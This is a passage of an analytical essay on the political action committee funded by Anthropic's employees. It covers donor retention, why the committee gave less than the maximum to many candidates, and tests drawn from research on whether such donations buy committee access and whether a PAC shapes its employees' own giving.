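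Li's argument should apply strongly to AnthroPAC, where a mostly Democratic group of employees funds a PAC that gives half its money to Republicans. So far there is little sign that donors are withdrawing their support. The 24 people giving $416 a month kept paying through five reports, even though the PAC made its first gift to the House Republicans' committee in June. But the public wouldn't have learned of that gift until about 20 July, so those reports cover only a few weeks of possible reaction. Most of the 51 people who gave $5,000 did so in a single payment and couldn't give more that year even if they approved.

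January 2027 will be a better test, because all 51 can then give again. If many of them don't, Li's theory would be a plausible explanation, though people also stop giving because they change jobs or because the election is over. A bipartisan board may help persuade them to keep giving, but it could also remind Democratic donors that half the money goes to Republicans.

AnthroPAC could have made larger gifts in 2026. It gave 55 of its 81 candidates less than the $3,500 maximum. On 14 October it still had $82,268 in the bank, enough to cover most of the $89,250 needed to raise all 55 to that amount. It chose to give some members more than others or to save the money for later. This fits the 2003 review better than it fits Li, because AnthroPAC probably would have spent the money if an extra $1,000 bought much goodwill.

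Other research helps explain the choice of recipients. In *Money in Exile* (2016), Powell and Grimmer studied House members who lost their committee seats because their party had lost an election. Business groups with an interest in the committee's work cut their donations to these members, even though the members' views and districts hadn't changed. The groups had apparently been paying for access to the committee as much as supporting the member.

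AnthroPAC's future filings will allow a similar test. If the PAC gives $3,500 to whoever holds the top posts on House Energy and Commerce in 2027 and drops members who have left the committee, access is the best explanation for its donations. If it keeps supporting Obernolte and Lieu whatever posts they hold, their interest in AI probably matters more.

Newer work suggests that a PAC can also influence its donors. Stuckatz (2022), in *How the Workplace Affects Employee Political Contributions*, followed employees who changed companies and found that their personal giving moved toward politicians favored by the new employer's PAC. Li's concern was the reverse, that donors' politics constrain the PAC. Both could happen in the same company, with some employees following the PAC's choices and others refusing to fund it.

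By October 2026, Anthropic's employees hadn't visibly followed their PAC's choices in their own donations. They made most of their gifts to Bores and Wiener before AnthroPAC had supported anyone, when there were no PAC choices to follow. The 2028 election cycle will be the first in which employees can see the PAC's choices before making their own.
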